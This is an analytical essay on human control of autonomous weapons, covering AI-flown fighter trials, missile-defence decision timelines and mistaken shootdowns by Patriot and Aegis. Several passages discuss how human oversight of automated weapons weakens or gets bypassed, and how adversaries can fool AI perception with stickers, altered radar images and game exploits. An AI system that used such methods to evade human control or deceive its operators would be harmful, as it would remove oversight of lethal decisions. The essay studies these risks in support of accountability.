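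That good record is not strong evidence that the safety pilots could have prevented a collision. At 1,200 miles per hour, it takes 1.1 seconds to cover 2,000 feet. An alert pilot could flip a switch in that time, but could hardly judge whether an unfamiliar manoeuvre was a mistake or a clever tactic. Much of the protection must have come from earlier decisions, such as starting with defensive flying and keeping the jets well apart. The developers also had to teach the agents to respect limits Falco had ignored. According to Defense News, the agents in the simulated fights had not yet learned the rules that keep a pilot from breaking the jet, or those that govern combat training.

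DARPA and the Air Force declined to say how often the X-62A won. Hefron said the purpose was to show that such agents could be tested safely in air combat. The closest thing to a published result is a remark by Kendall, then Air Force Secretary, who flew in the X-62A in May 2024 and said the agent had "roughly an even fight" with an experienced pilot.

Kendall's flight also shows how easily official accounts can exaggerate what an agent does. The jet manoeuvred at more than 550 miles per hour in pursuit of a crewed aircraft (Copp, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*, 2024). An Air Force press release claimed that neither Kendall nor the safety pilot touched the controls at any point. Four Air Force officers later investigated this claim and reported in the service's own journal that it was false (Browne, Harp and colleagues, *Ready, Fire, Aim*, 2025). The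 agent was active only during parts of the flight. It could not take off, set up the fight, end it safely or land, and it relied on a continuous feed of the other aircraft's position. When the officers raised the matter, the Air Force corrected the release.

### Measuring pilots' trust

DARPA and the Air Force both said ACE was meant to build trust more than to win. They imagined a pilot managing the wider battle while an agent handles the dogfight. A pilot who distrusts the agent will keep watching it and gain little from its help, while one who trusts it too much may miss its errors, a form of automation bias.

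The researchers tried to measure pilots' trust in the AI agents from their physiological responses as well as their opinions. At the University of Iowa, Air Force test pilots flew in two-seat L-29 jet trainers with cockpit sensors that recorded these responses. DARPA said the recordings gave researchers clues to whether a pilot trusted the agent. In January 2023, the Test Pilot School held a simulator event to assess how well pilots and agents were aligned, and planned further flights in the X-62A to calibrate trust.

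Such measurements are hard to interpret because a pilot's heart may race when the agent seems unreliable, but also when the battle is demanding or the aircraft is turning hard. Even a perfect measure of trust would not show whether the trust was justified. After AlphaDogfight, Javorsek said the event would be a success if it convinced even a couple of pilots that the agent was making smart decisions. A good demonstration can convince pilots without showing how often the agent fails. Trust in one version may also not be justified for the next when developers change software as quickly as the X-62A team did.

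### The flights of 2026

By September 2026, AI agents were routinely flying mock dogfights, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. Researchers had started using more ordinary aircraft and had turned to combat beyond visual range, in which pilots find opponents with sensors and attack with missiles from many miles away.

In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent had flown an F-16 from a project called VENOM, which converts standard F-16s into test aircraft. A kit connects the agent to the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software. A pilot stays in the cockpit and can flip a switch to change between human and AI control. DARPA calls this arrangement "human on the loop."

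A pilot aboard has considerable advantages over a remote supervisor, because the pilot can take over without a radio link and the aircraft remains flyable when the agent is off. But the pilot still has to notice that something is wrong and understand the situation well enough to fly out of it, and a pilot who passes out in a hard turn cannot switch the agent off.

The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs) carry no crew, so people must direct them from elsewhere. In early October, a pilot controlled a YFQ-44A, the prototype of Anduril's Fury, from an F-22 for the first time, as D'Urso (2026) reports in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*. The pilot acted as an airborne "quarterback", giving the aircraft high-level directives, according to Stassis (2026) in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*. Such directives can change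 the aircraft's task, but they leave little scope for correcting a bad manoeuvre halfway through.

On 26 October, two Furies flew coordinated combat manoeuvres for the first time, over a test range in Nevada. Using Hivemind, software from the US company Shield AI, they flew in formation and carried out tactics against airborne opponents beyond visual range (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). The best available description of the human role is an AI-generated summary attached to an article in Greek (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026, *FQ-44A Fury*). According to that summary, an operator on the ground gave general instructions and did not have to guide the aircraft continuously.

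Sweden's Saab reported in November that its own agents had flown the Gripen E, an operational fighter, in combat scenarios beyond visual range. Halldale Group's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* reports that the agents had trained for millions of simulated flight hours. Saab intends them either to support a pilot in the cockpit or to fly uncrewed aircraft alongside a piloted one. It said it had built safety and control into the development process, but gave no details of how a person could overrule an agent during the trials.

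### Perception, data and deception

Browne and colleagues had argued a year earlier that the Air Force was relying on technology that did not yet work. They accepted that agents could solve the geometry of a dogfight but had doubts about everything the trials had left out.

The trials also left out perception. In combat, a pilot's displays may show friendly aircraft as enemies, enemies as friends, or aircraft that do not exist. Pilots have to build their own picture from conflicting sources, and a good pilot knows when that picture is unreliable and looks for more information. The agents in AlphaDogfight and the X-62A received their opponent's position, so their success is not evidence that they can do this.

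A test in the summer of 2026 partly answered the objection. The X-62A carried a pod that detects the heat of other aircraft, and agents used its data to fly 27 intercepts over eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). The aircraft guided itself into position against a T-38, a jet trainer (Ryan, 2026, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*). This shows that agents can fly against a real target using an onboard sensor. But approaching a T-38 on a test flight is much easier than deciding which of many contacts is hostile, and a mistake in that decision could lead to an attack on the wrong aircraft.

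The officers' second concern was a shortage of training data. American pilots' two most recent shootdowns of crewed fighters were in 1999 and 2017, and much of the military's data on air combat is secret, unlabelled or out of date. The article also cites a breast cancer detection program whose accuracy fell from 93% to 70% when researchers moved it to a different hospital. If differences in lighting and camera procedures can reduce accuracy that much, an unfamiliar enemy radar might cause serious trouble.

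Agents such as Falco and Saab's learn from simulated fights, so the lack of past combat matters less to them than the accuracy of the simulator. But Browne and colleagues argued that a simulation contains only what its designers already know. An agent that trains against a wrong estimate of an enemy missile's range may learn to turn away too late. Human pilots train on the same wrong estimate, but the officers believe that people are far better at improvising once they discover the error. The Gripen and Fury flights show that agents can carry skills from a simulator into a real aircraft, but not how those agents would respond to a weapon nobody had thought to simulate.

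Deception is the hardest of the three problems to test. Researchers have used small stickers to make an image-recognition program mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign. In another study, subtle changes to radar images caused programs to misidentify military vehicles up to 64% of the time. KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human, lost more than 97% of its games to a strategy designed to exploit its blind spots. Banger's descent to the minimum altitude was a mild attack of this sort, and it failed because Heron's developers already knew about the weakness. An enemy would look for weaknesses they had not found.

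When DARPA announced the VENOM flight, its programme manager, James Valpiani, said that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI would perform, and how far people could trust it, in the confusion of modern war. A follow-on programme will test several agents at once in more realistic scenarios. The summary attached to the Greek article lists poor communications and electronic warfare as subjects for future tests of the Fury.

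Browne and colleagues went too far in calling the problems closer to insurmountable barriers than to technical hurdles. Within about a year of their article, agents were flying intercepts with data from a real sensor. The article also pointed to the failure of self-driving cars, although Waymo was by then carrying paying passengers without a driver in several American cities. It recommended that the Air Force buy only enough CCAs for experiments until the aircraft had proved effective against realistic opposition, advice that does not depend on such strong claims. The Air Force has moved faster, ordering both the Fury and a rival design, General Atomics' FQ-42 Vengeance, into production. It wants at least 500 CCAs by 2032.

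### Flying and firing

Most of these trials concerned authority over flying, meaning who steers the aircraft and who can take over or redirect it. Authority over firing is separate. A person could fly by hand while a computer decided when to shoot, or approve every shot while an agent did all the flying. The dispute over meaningful human control is mainly about firing, so an aircraft that flies itself does not necessarily violate that standard.

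In July 2026, a YFQ-44A became the first CCA to fire a missile, launching an inert AIM-120 over the Mojave Desert at a target that existed only as data (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*). The U.S. Air Force said in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons". A human operator would keep command of the aircraft at all times and make any decision to release a weapon. The operator would therefore be in the loop for firing, even when only supervising the flying (on the loop).

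The same announcement quoted General Dale White, who oversees major weapons programmes, as saying that a CCA can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". White was probably describing the steps that follow a person's decision, such as passing target data to the missile and launching it. The declaration about human operators rules out the other reading, that the aircraft fires by itself whenever a target meets conditions a pilot set earlier. The Air Force has continued to emphasise human control when presenting its tests. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) reports that when the Air Force announced the Vengeance's first missile launch on 30 November, it stressed that earlier flights had checked that the aircraft carried out operators' commands precisely.

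The rule is clear about who decides, but not about how much that person must know. An agent that chooses where to fly also affects what its sensors detect, which target it can attack and when it can shoot. The operator may be far away and see only what the sensors and software provide. In Breaking Defense (2026), Anduril's Mark Shushnar calls the July test a "beyond-line-of-sight strike". If the software has mistaken a friendly aircraft for an enemy, an operator who relies on its display is unlikely to notice.

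Whether the operator has time to check depends heavily on the weapon. Two fighters flying straight at each other with a combined speed of 1,200 miles per hour would cross the 3,000-foot range of AlphaDogfight's simulated gun in 1.7 seconds. Falco gained its advantage in fractions of a second, so requiring a person to approve each burst would have removed that advantage. In practice, the operator would have to give permission before the opponent came into range.

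Missiles allow more time. Suppose a CCA detects an opponent at 80 kilometres, must fire by 50 kilometres to keep its advantage, and closes at 600 metres per second. It has 50 seconds in which to fire. If the sensors need 20 seconds to identify the target, the operator has 30 seconds to decide, which may be enough for one shot. But planners have suggested that one crewed fighter might control three to eight CCAs. If they all requested permission to fire at the same moment, a pilot who considered each shot in turn would have ten seconds per decision with three CCAs and less than four with eight.

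On 1 December, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, warned that connecting so many sensors could "risk drowning people in the data". He argues that the person making lethal decisions should face simple, largely intuitive choices (Trevithick, 2026, *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*). A clear display would certainly help a pilot who also has an aircraft to fly. But given Sharkey's warning about fast, automatic reasoning, a display that makes it easy to approve a shot may also make it harder for the pilot to see why the shot would be wrong.

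Human approval also requires a working communications link. According to Browne and colleagues, Air Force leaders in early 2023 wanted CCAs that could operate independently when an enemy jammed their communications, but by late 2024 they wanted tight control over a direct line-of-sight link. Kendall said that an aircraft that lost contact would return to base by default. That default keeps a person in charge of every shot, but it also lets an enemy remove a CCA from the fight by jamming its link, and shooting down the controlling fighter could remove several at once. The officers regard this vulnerability as a reason to doubt the value of CCAs. It would also give commanders a reason to relax the rule in a war. An aircraft that can already fly, find a target and carry out a launch by itself might need little more than new software and permission to attack without human approval.

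## Missile defence: how the seconds of an engagement are spent

Some air defences have had the software and the permission to fire automatically for decades. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that the Phalanx gun, the US Navy's Aegis system and the US Army's Patriot batteries can all fire without anyone approving each shot, under conditions that people set beforehand. Aegis links the radars, computers and missiles of a cruiser or destroyer. Patriot is a land-based system that protects troops, bases and cities from aircraft and missiles. All three go through much the same steps in an engagement. How much control a person has depends on which steps require a human decision and how long the system can wait for it.

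### From detection to intercept

An engagement begins with detection. A radar sends out radio pulses and picks up echoes from whatever reflects them, including birds, waves and rain. Software discards most of these echoes because no operator could examine them all. The main Aegis radar can search, track and guide missiles at the same time, and can follow more than 100 targets, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). People influence this step mostly in advance, by positioning the ship and choosing how the radar searches.

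A single echo shows only where something was. In the tracking step, the computer links successive echoes to work out an object's speed and heading. According to Naval Sea Systems Command, the Navy's engineering organisation, Aegis also merges data from several sensors into one track. Operators usually see the finished track, so they may not notice if the computer has confused two objects.

Identification is harder to automate. The computer can compare a track's speed, height and route with those of known threats. It can also send a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but a friendly aircraft with broken equipment will not reply. A person can add information that the computer lacks, such as a flight plan, a radio call or a report from another ship. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes misidentified an Iranian airliner and shot it down, and in 2003 a Patriot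 battery did the same to a British Tornado jet.

The computer then ranks the threats, for example by how soon each will arrive, and matches them with weapons. On an Aegis ship, operators select the weapon, while the computer calculates when to fire and where the interceptor will meet its target. An operator can change the ranking or hold fire, but has to trust the calculations.

Launch is the last step at which a person can easily prevent an attack. A Patriot interceptor flies toward a point that the computer calculated before firing, receives corrections by radio and then follows the target with its own radar, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. An operator can stop the interceptor only if it accepts an abort command. Finally, the system checks whether the target is still flying, and either the computer or a person decides whether to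 fire again.

### How much time is left to decide

A ship under attack from a low-flying missile has to complete these steps after the missile appears over the horizon. The curve of the Earth hides it until then. A radar can first see it at a distance of roughly:

horizon in km = 4.12(√h₁ + √h₂)

Here h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres, and the factor 4.12 allows for the slight bending of radio waves in ordinary air. If the radar is 20 metres above the sea and the missile is flying at 5 metres, the missile first appears on the radar 27.6 kilometres away.

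Assume also that the ship needs 4 seconds to form a track, that its interceptor averages 900 metres per second, and that the captain wants to destroy the missile 10 kilometres away. These are illustrative values and do not describe any real system. If the missile flies at v kilometres per second, the time left to decide is:

decision window = (27.6 − 10)/v − 4 − 10/0.9

A missile at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, takes 59 seconds to fly from the horizon to the intercept point. Tracking takes 4 of those seconds and the interceptor's flight takes 11, which leaves about 44 for identification, ranking, weapon assignment and the decision to fire. At 850 metres per second, the missile covers the same distance in 21 seconds, which leaves about 6 for the same steps.

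Real conditions can be much worse than those in the example. In 20 Navy live-fire exercises discussed by CIMSEC, a forum for naval analysts, the range at which an Aegis radar began to track its target varied three- to fourfold with the weather and sea. If bad conditions halved the detection range, even the slower missile would reach the 10-kilometre line before an interceptor could. The ship would have to fire at once and accept a closer intercept.

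An aircraft's radar has a much more distant horizon than a ship's. From 5,000 metres up, the horizon for the same missile is about 300 kilometres away, so the radar's power is likely to limit its range instead. If an aircraft detected the faster missile at 60 kilometres and sent its track to the ship, the crew would again have 44 seconds. A satellite that detected the heat of the launch might give even more warning. However, the ship can fire earlier only if it also receives a track accurate enough to aim with. Without one, the crew can still use the time to check for friendly aircraft and prepare the ship's weapons.

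A salvo has the opposite effect if one officer must judge every missile:

| Situation | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| One missile, detected at 27.6 km | 44 s | 6 s |
| One missile, detected at 60 km | 152 s | 44 s |
| Four at once, detected at 27.6 km | 11 s each | 1.4 s each |
| Four at once, detected at 60 km | 38 s each | 11 s each |

Missiles that arrive one after another can also overwhelm a crew. Suppose one of the slower missiles crosses the horizon every 10 seconds, and the officer needs 15 seconds to judge each. The officer falls another five seconds behind with every missile, and decides on the first six in time but is about a second too late on the seventh.

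### Who chooses the mode, and which targets qualify

Crews can operate air defences in three broad ways. In manual operation, a person chooses the target and orders the shot. In operation by approval, the machine chooses the target and waits for permission. Both keep a human in the loop. In automatic operation with a veto, the machine fires unless a person stops it, which leaves the human on the loop.

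Official mode names can be misleading. The Phalanx's manual mode, for instance, is closer to human approval of an engagement than to manual control. In automatic mode, the gun assesses a contact by its movement, including whether it is approaching, whether its speed is within set limits and whether it could still hit the ship. It does not check for a friendly identification code, so the crew must keep friendly aircraft clear or take the gun out of automatic mode.

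Aegis gives crews more control over which targets qualify. Operators enter "doctrine statements", which tell the computer what to do automatically when a track meets certain conditions. One might allow the ship to fire at anything that flies below 50 metres, exceeds 250 metres per second, is heading for the ship and does not identify itself as friendly. Americans for Responsible Innovation says the software in older systems such as Aegis and Patriot consists of simple if-then rules, whose results engineers can trace. Such a rule is predictable, but a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder could still meet its conditions.

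The decision to allow automatic firing involves several levels of command. The commander of a group of ships sets its alert level, and each ship's captain, or the tactical action officer in the captain's absence, is responsible for how the ship uses its weapons. *Weapon Posture 1*, a set of Navy training slides from the 1990s published by the Federation of American Scientists, describes three numbered postures. In the most ready one, a ship's systems could be set to track and engage automatically at the command's discretion, but operators still had to take further steps before any weapon could fire. Postures could also differ by type of warfare. *Battle Group Operations*, also from the Federation, describes the Fifth Fleet, which operates in the Middle East, as being at a higher state of readiness against aircraft than against submarines.

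Patriot has separate modes for identifying targets and for engaging them. In a 1987 manual, the U.S. Army describes identification as automatic or manual, and engagement as automatic or semiautomatic. A crew could therefore keep the decision to fire while relying on the computer to identify the target.

After the mistaken shootdowns of 2003, the Army tightened its rules. By 2020, crews could engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, "to reduce the risk of fratricide", according to the Army manual quoted by Brookings. For ballistic missiles and for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal, the operator could choose the mode and typically chose automatic. These rules require a human decision where people are more likely to have time for one, but they also depend on the computer classifying targets correctly. If it mistakes a friendly jet for an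 anti-radiation missile, as the Patriot that shot down the Tornado did, the jet may qualify for automatic firing.

### Why a veto is weaker than approval

With 44 seconds to decide, an operator can usually work out what is happening and approve or prevent a launch. With six, the outcome may depend on what the system does when the operator does nothing. Suppose the operator needs eight seconds to judge the faster contact. A system that requires approval would launch the interceptor too late to meet a missile at 10 kilometres, while one that fires automatically would already have launched it by the time the operator realised that the contact was a friendly jet.

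A commander who expects missiles and has no friendly aircraft nearby has good reason to choose automatic fire, but the same choice would be much harder to justify near a busy air route. Official rules on autonomous weapons often make exceptions for defensive systems, but a commander still has to weigh the risk of being hit by a missile against the risk of shooting down the wrong aircraft.

An automatic system may not leave the operator six seconds, because it fires as soon as the track is ready unless someone has programmed a delay. In the example, an interceptor launched immediately meets the faster missile 12.5 kilometres from the ship. Waiting the full six seconds brings the intercept in to 10 kilometres and leaves about three seconds less for a second attempt if the first interceptor misses. The crew must decide before the attack whether a chance to veto is worth losing that time.

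Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, calls human approval a natural fail-safe because the machine waits for it before each engagement. A machine that a person only supervises carries on until that person notices a fault, understands it and acts. The supervisor's veto is therefore better at ending a series of mistakes than at preventing the first. If a faulty system fired every five seconds and its supervisor needed 12 seconds from the first launch to stop it, it would fire three interceptors. Scharre warns that, in the worst case, an autonomous weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition.

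An operator's approval can also mean little if there is no time to question the machine's decision. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, examined automated features in 28 air defence systems and concluded that operators had moved from active control to passive supervision. They argue that operators need to understand how the system selects targets, understand the situation around them and be able to scrutinise the machine's decision. Operators can learn much of how the system selects targets in training, but understanding the situation and scrutinising the decision take time during the battle.

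### Golden Dome

The United States now plans to defend its whole territory against attacks that could leave even less time. President Trump ordered the programme, later named Golden Dome, in January 2025. The existing homeland defence has a single layer of ground-based interceptors intended for a small attack from North Korea, as an official explained in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities* (2026). Golden Dome is also meant to counter attacks from China and Russia. Arms Control Today's *Golden Dome Czar Studying Architecture Options* described leaked plans that included one layer of interceptors in space and three on land. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, confirmed in the Reagan Foundation's *Defending the Homeland* (2025) that he aims to have a first version working by summer 2028.

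The shortest deadlines are in the boost phase, when a missile's rocket motors are still burning. The heat of the launch is visible from space for only three to five minutes, according to The Cipher Brief. A 2026 physics talk, *The "Golden Dome": Space-Based Interceptors and Their Implications*, points out that interceptors on land, at sea or in aircraft cannot reach an intercontinental missile from a safe distance in that time. This is the main argument for putting interceptors in orbit.

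Suppose that satellites need 45 seconds to detect and track a launch, and the nearest interceptor needs 120 seconds to reach the missile. That leaves 15 seconds to decide if the missile's motors burn for three minutes, or 135 seconds if they burn for five. Scientific American reports a Congressional Budget Office estimate that stopping 10 intercontinental missiles launched nearly at once would take around 7,800 interceptor satellites. With the three-minute burn, a single officer would have 1.5 seconds to consider each of the 10 missiles.

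Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, believes that such timelines rule out any human in or on the loop. In the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Virtual CRT Space Based Interceptors* (2025), she gives the example of an interceptor chasing a hypersonic glider. The interceptor acquires its target less than about seven seconds after its last update from outside. This example supports her view less than it seems to, because those seconds come after launch, when an interceptor must steer itself anyway, and a person could have authorised the shot earlier.

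Porter's argument about scale is stronger. In a large attack, the system would have to match many interceptors with many missiles, identify decoys and cope with jammed communications. Porter expects that no command centre would have a complete picture of such a battle as it happened. Without that picture, a supervisor would have little basis for a veto.

Officials have been less definite. Defense One (2025) reported that briefing slides for industry in August 2025 mentioned AI-enabled fire control, but officials did not explain what this would mean in practice. Dan Wald, an AI director at the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, suggested moving people from "in the loop" to "on the loop". In April 2026, Guetlein (2026), in *Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein, Director of Golden Dome for America*, promised senators that the system would "expand decision space", but did not address who would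 approve an intercept.

That phrase seems to refer mainly to the President's decisions. At the Reagan Foundation event, Guetlein and Air Force Secretary Troy Meink spoke of giving the President more time or room to decide in a crisis. Golden Dome's computers might therefore choose which missiles to intercept, faster than people could, so that the President had longer to consider how to respond.

After a test in June 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that a system had "autonomously cued, targeted, and eliminated" many incoming threats, according to Defense Daily. His announcement left open whether a person could have stopped the system. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson said the first large tests were meant to validate software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). Guetlein told Air & Space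 Forces Magazine and other reporters that the Pentagon's independent testing office did not oversee the June test. The result is some evidence that the components can work together, but it gives little indication of how they would tell a real attack from a false alarm.

In September, Guetlein gave the clearest official account so far, saying that command and control could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, with more automation as the threat accelerated. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, support the programme but object that this leaves open who decides that the threat has accelerated, and which attacks the system may then handle alone. An enemy might also learn what triggers the shift to more automation. If the trigger were a large number of launches, for instance, the enemy could use decoys to push the system into automatic operation.

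Gopalaswamy and Dant want officials to write and rehearse the rules in advance. They point to Israel's civil defence alerts, which can go out within seconds of a radar detection without human involvement. The comparison supports rehearsing the rules, but a mistaken intercept could destroy another country's peaceful space launch and start a crisis, whereas a false alert mostly sends people to shelters for no reason.

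The US may never build space-based boost-phase interceptors, the layer with the shortest deadlines. Guetlein has said it will not produce them if they are not affordable and scalable, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors*. After the boost phase, an intercontinental missile coasts through space for about 20 minutes, which could give a person time to approve each shot against a few missiles. Against hundreds, an officer who needed 15 seconds for each decision could make only 80, even if all 20 minutes were available.

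## Mistaken shootdowns: what operators did with the power to intervene

A person with enough time to approve or stop a shot may still make the wrong decision. Since 1988, US air defence crews have mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner, a British jet and two US Navy fighters. Official inquiries into these cases describe, in varying detail, what the computer got wrong, what the crew knew and how they responded.

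### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado descending toward its base in Kuwait. The aircraft was at about 18,000 feet, and both crew members died. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The computer had classified the Tornado as a missile, partly because of its flight path. The criteria covered many anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and a jet beginning its descent met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based only on the known threat from Iraq.

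The Tornado also failed to answer the battery's encrypted friend-or-foe query. Its transponder had a fault, probably in the power supply, and the cockpit gave the crew no warning. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry called this "autonomous" operation, meaning the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the weapon fired by itself.

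Accounts differ on how long the crew had. The Ministry of Defence says about one minute. FlightGlobal, an aviation publication, reports less than a minute and says the newly trained operators were monitoring up to 50 tracks. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than 10 seconds. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist who studied the shootdowns for the US Army Research Laboratory. With a minute, the crew might have asked the neighbouring battery about the track, but in 10 seconds they could do little more than accept or reject what the screen showed.

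The crew fired, as their rules allowed. The British inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the symbol had been right, waiting could have let an anti-radiation missile destroy the radar and kill people nearby. US Central Command found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The battery's mode is unclear. Bode and Watts say US forces used Patriot in automatic mode during the war, but according to the British summary, the crew launched the missile, which suggests a person gave the order.

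After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before any shot. Some units therefore left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone readied them. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this precaution failed on 2 April.

Electromagnetic interference had created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director, who was overseeing several batteries from battalion level, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted to prepare for an attack, and had either forgotten or never known that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The first launcher to become ready fired. Hawley believes that the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 while searching for the nonexistent missile. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed. UPI (2003) reported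 that White had listed avoiding Patriots among his top concerns in his last email home.

The standby arrangement was meant to put a human in the loop, but it made an order to get ready equivalent to an order to fire, which wasn't obvious to the person giving it. The director could still have aborted the interceptor in flight, and an Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to do so. Hawley attributes that judgment to hindsight bias and says the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. The official investigation was more critical. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that two batteries had misidentified the jet and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. The published summary gave no details of the violations, so it is hard to say which account is fairer to the crews.

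### Why the crews trusted the machine

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who headed the Army's air defence branch, asked how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Researchers from the Army Research Laboratory read the inquiry documents, interviewed people involved with Patriot and watched crews train. They identified two main causes of the shootdowns.

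They called the first cause "undisciplined automation". Designers had automated functions without enough regard for the effect on operators. Operators had to handle whatever the computer could not, but according to Hawley, developers paid little attention to what those tasks were or whether people could do them. Several tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but developers did not fully correct the problem, and the Army did not teach crews about it.

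An engineer told Hawley that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s US system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are many more aircraft and the computer is more likely to confuse one object with another. When the Army first fielded Patriot, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles made the Army more confident in it.

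The second cause was "automation misuse", or relying on the machine more than its performance justified. Hawley describes a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". The Army's own inquiry criticised training that emphasised rote drills over judgment. A crew could master the drill for firing at a missile without learning to ask whether the missile was real. But the researchers did not place most of the blame on the crews, because earlier decisions by designers, trainers and commanders had encouraged this behaviour.

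In an unpublished 1992 paper, Hawley had warned that using Patriot in automatic mode would lead to trouble. He was therefore not a neutral observer, but the early warning also makes his explanation more credible, since he did not invent it after the shootdowns. He says specialists in his field are good at predicting the kinds of errors that will occur, but poor at predicting when or how often.

Hawley's later work focused on expertise. *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) argues that inadequately trained operators and extensive automation can together produce a "de facto fully automated system", in which a human is on the loop in name only. Experts know how the computer classifies targets, when it is likely to be wrong and what other information to check. That knowledge takes years to develop, but the Army often moved people to other jobs before they acquired it. Hawley's team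 tested a training programme with more demanding practice and got positive results. The Army made more training equipment available to units but did little to adopt the new way of teaching.

By 2017 Hawley was no longer sure what adequate training for this role would look like. He had come to think that it was often unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. He still supported a high level of automation against a large ballistic missile attack, which could overwhelm people who tried to control each engagement closely.

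The Army added a feature called Weapon Safe, which replaced the improvised use of standby and required operators to consent explicitly to an engagement. It also began to include cases like those of 2003 in training and to encourage crews to question the computer's classifications. The Air Force, which already had operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. This prevented further mistakes in Iraq, but it might also have prevented the units from stopping a ballistic missile in time. Hawley notes that, luckily, there were no more to stop. Operational tests of later software still produced mistaken shootdowns, especially when events departed from the script.

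### Iran Air 655: correct data, wrong decision

The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes made nearly the opposite mistake on 3 July 1988. The ship's Aegis system had correct data about an airliner's altitude, but the crew misread or confused it, and the captain decided to fire. The missiles destroyed Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard.

The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. It appeared on radar at 10:47 a.m., and the captain decided to fire at 10:51, according to Bode and Watts. The crew had mistaken it for an Iranian F-14 fighter and sent several warnings. When it did not reply, they took it to be hostile, although its pilots were probably not listening on the channels the ship used.

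In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, after the Stark's captain had decided not to fire at it. The Navy then gave captains in the region more freedom to use force. Will Rogers, the captain of the Vincennes, therefore had reason to worry about waiting too long to fire.

Aegis showed that the airliner was climbing, but members of the crew told Rogers that it was descending toward the ship. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) discusses two possible explanations. Aegis may have automatically changed the airliner's track number, the label operators use to refer to a contact, from 4474 to 4131, then given 4474 to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who then asked about 4474 would have received information about the Navy aircraft, which was descending. Alternatively, someone may have mistaken the airliner's falling distance from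 the ship for a falling altitude.

Either mistake would have been easier to catch with a better display. The display did not directly show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so during a battle operators had to compare its altitude at different times and work out the change in their heads, on paper or with a calculator. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which was developing Aegis, had argued fiercely in the 1970s for adding a climb-or-descent indicator. The official investigation blamed human error and found that Aegis had worked as designed. Both findings can be true of a system that stores the correct altitude but makes it hard to use.

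The frigate USS Sides received the same tactical data as the Vincennes through a link between the ships. Its captain did not fire, because the airliner had not behaved like a combat aircraft. The Sides was not part of the gunboat battle, so its crew probably had fewer distractions. According to Bode and Watts, specialists aboard the Sides recognised the airliner's civilian transponder code almost exactly when the Vincennes launched its missiles.

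The Vincennes crew had four minutes, 48 times the five-second minimum that Jacqueline Viteznik proposed between a machine's recommendation and a lethal attack, and the captain made the decision to fire. But his understanding of the situation was badly wrong. Article 36 argued that meaningful human control requires "adequate information" about the target, and his decision did not meet that condition.

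### A catalogue of 28 air defence systems

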